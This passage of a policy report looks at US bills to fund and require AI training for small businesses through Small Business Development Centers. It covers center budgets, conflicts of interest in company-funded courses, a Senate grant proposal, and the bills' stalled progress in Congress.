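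Google also backs the Chamber's free courses. NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership gives small and medium-sized manufacturers technical assistance.

Company money has let this training start quickly, without waiting for Congress. But an instructor whose course depends on Google may find it awkward to tell a florist that she doesn't need AI, or that a competitor's tool would suit her better. A company can also end its support when its priorities change. The AI-WISE Act would partly address the conflict of interest by providing neutral material that any center could use, but it would not pay the instructors if a company withdrew.

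### Whether the centers can absorb the work

In 2022 the SBA allocated $138 million to the SBDC program, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *Small Business Development Centers Improvement Act of 2022* (2022). A bill that year would have authorized $175 million, so its supporters evidently thought the centers could use more money even before anyone was asking them to teach generative AI.

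The centers' hosts must match the federal grant, partly in cash and partly with things such as office space. Doubling the $138 million to account for the match and dividing it among nearly 1,000 offices gives about $276,000 each. That is enough for perhaps two or three advisers and their expenses, so an office that size would have to cut something else to add a specialist.

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 offices each had one adviser work on AI one day a week, and an adviser costs $90,000 a year, the time would cost $18,000 per office, or $18 million in all, which is 13% of the 2022 federal grant. If each adviser spent 25 of those days running workshops for 15 owners each, the network would reach 375,000 owners a year, or about 1% of the country's small businesses.

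Supporters can reply that much of this wouldn't be extra work. An owner who comes in for help with a marketing plan can draft it with AI during the same appointment, and the adviser may save time. The centers also started AI U without Congress requiring it. The argument is strongest for online courses, because the SBA pays to produce a course once and can offer it to thousands more owners at little extra cost.

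That reply is convincing for a basic introduction to AI but much less so for individual advice, which takes an adviser's time with every owner and which Hoang said was scarce. Research on business training also gives more reason to expect results from intensive consulting than from short courses. If the duty is unfunded, centers would tend to offer the cheaper kind of help, since they can meet the duty with a workshop and a link to the SBA's website.

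The SBA's record on earlier duties is another reason for doubt. In 2018 Congress told it, as part of the annual defense bill, to promote employee ownership of small businesses. At the November markup, LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, said the agency still hadn't started the program, and Williams agreed that it should "finally" carry out the requirements. The committee then approved another bill telling it to do so. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee a working program, though an AI duty might fare better because the centers are already interested.

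The centers' partners could lose funding. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting $167 million from the SBA's training and advice programs by ending 15 that it called duplicative. The SBDCs were not among them. If Congress made such a cut, owners who now go to other SBA-funded advisers would have more reason to turn to the SBDCs, just as the centers took on AI. The AI-WISE Act also relies on those other advisers to publicize the courses. Members had an early chance to raise these issues at the hearing on the SBA's Office of Entrepreneurial Development, scheduled for 22 July.

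Even an unfunded law could be useful because it would make AI help a permanent part of what the centers do, which would matter if Google lost interest. It would also strengthen the centers' case when they ask the Appropriations Committee for money. But these benefits would come in later years, and an owner who visited a center right after the bill became law would probably notice no difference.

### A Senate bill with room for grants

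Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, have proposed a larger program in their Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026) describes the bill, which would put the Department of Commerce in charge of writing the training material, in coordination with the SBA. SBDCs, women's business centers and other SBA partners would deliver the training.

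The subjects are more practical than those in the AI-WISE Act. They include accounting, supply chains, government contracting and exporting, with separate training for rural and tribal businesses and for advanced manufacturers. A machine shop in Kansas might get more from a lesson on using AI to prepare a contract bid than from one on how models work. But the senators' summary doesn't list privacy or the limits of AI, the subjects the Democrats on the House committee cared about most.

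The bill would let the commerce secretary create grants for organizations that provide the training. At least a quarter of any grant money would go toward small businesses in rural or underserved communities. These grants come closer than either House bill to Hoang's request to fund the roads, but the summary gives no amount, and the department could pay for them with private donations. If AI companies were the main donors, the program would have the same conflict of interest as existing company-funded courses.

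Commerce would also have to update the material at least every two years, which is a long time in AI, and report regularly to Congress on the program's impact. The reports would be an improvement on the House training bills, neither of which would require anyone to find out whether owners benefited.

Cantwell also introduced a Senate version of the cheaper bill, the AI for Main Street Act, early in the year with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill has backing from 3C (2026).

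### Congress since the hearing

The Senate received both House training bills on 26 January and sent them to its Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. As of June, CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation, listed no further action on either the AI for Main Street Act or the AI-WISE Act. H.R. 8881 passed the House five months after the other two, which left the Senate less time to consider it.

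A bill can have almost unanimous support in the House and still stall in the Senate. When Williams opened the November markup, he said the House had already passed 18 small-business bills that year, all of which were awaiting Senate consideration. Senate floor time is short, and senators may not push for a vote on a bill even if none of them strongly opposes it.

Another bill would address the shortage of capital that Williams mentioned in January. The Small Business Technological Act (H.R. 915), from Alford and Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat, would let owners use loans from the SBA's main lending program to buy business software, cloud services and AI tools. Alford said uncertainty over whether such purchases qualify had slowed lending. The House debated the bill on 23 June, but Williams postponed the vote because too few members were present. The change could help a wholesaler that wants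 to spend $60,000 connecting AI to its inventory and orders, but few small firms have integrated AI that deeply. Firms that only want a $20 chatbot subscription don't need a government-backed loan.

AI bills from other committees also moved slowly after the hearing. None of the 11 that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. On 29 September Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would make the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal trust fund, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). The fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities rather than business owners. Still,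 Congress could pay for AI training without taking money from existing programs if members were willing to charge AI companies for it.

A small measure can still pass before this Congress ends, without floor time of its own, if it is added to a larger bill, as the employee-ownership law was to the 2018 defense bill. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress. That should be easy for the training bills under Democratic majorities, since nearly every Democrat who voted on the AI for Main Street Act supported it, and Cisneros was an early cosponsor of both. Velázquez, who spent two years on the AI-WISE Act, did not run for reelection, so someone else will have to sponsor it. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may well lead the committee in January, which would improve the chances of the bill that allows grants.
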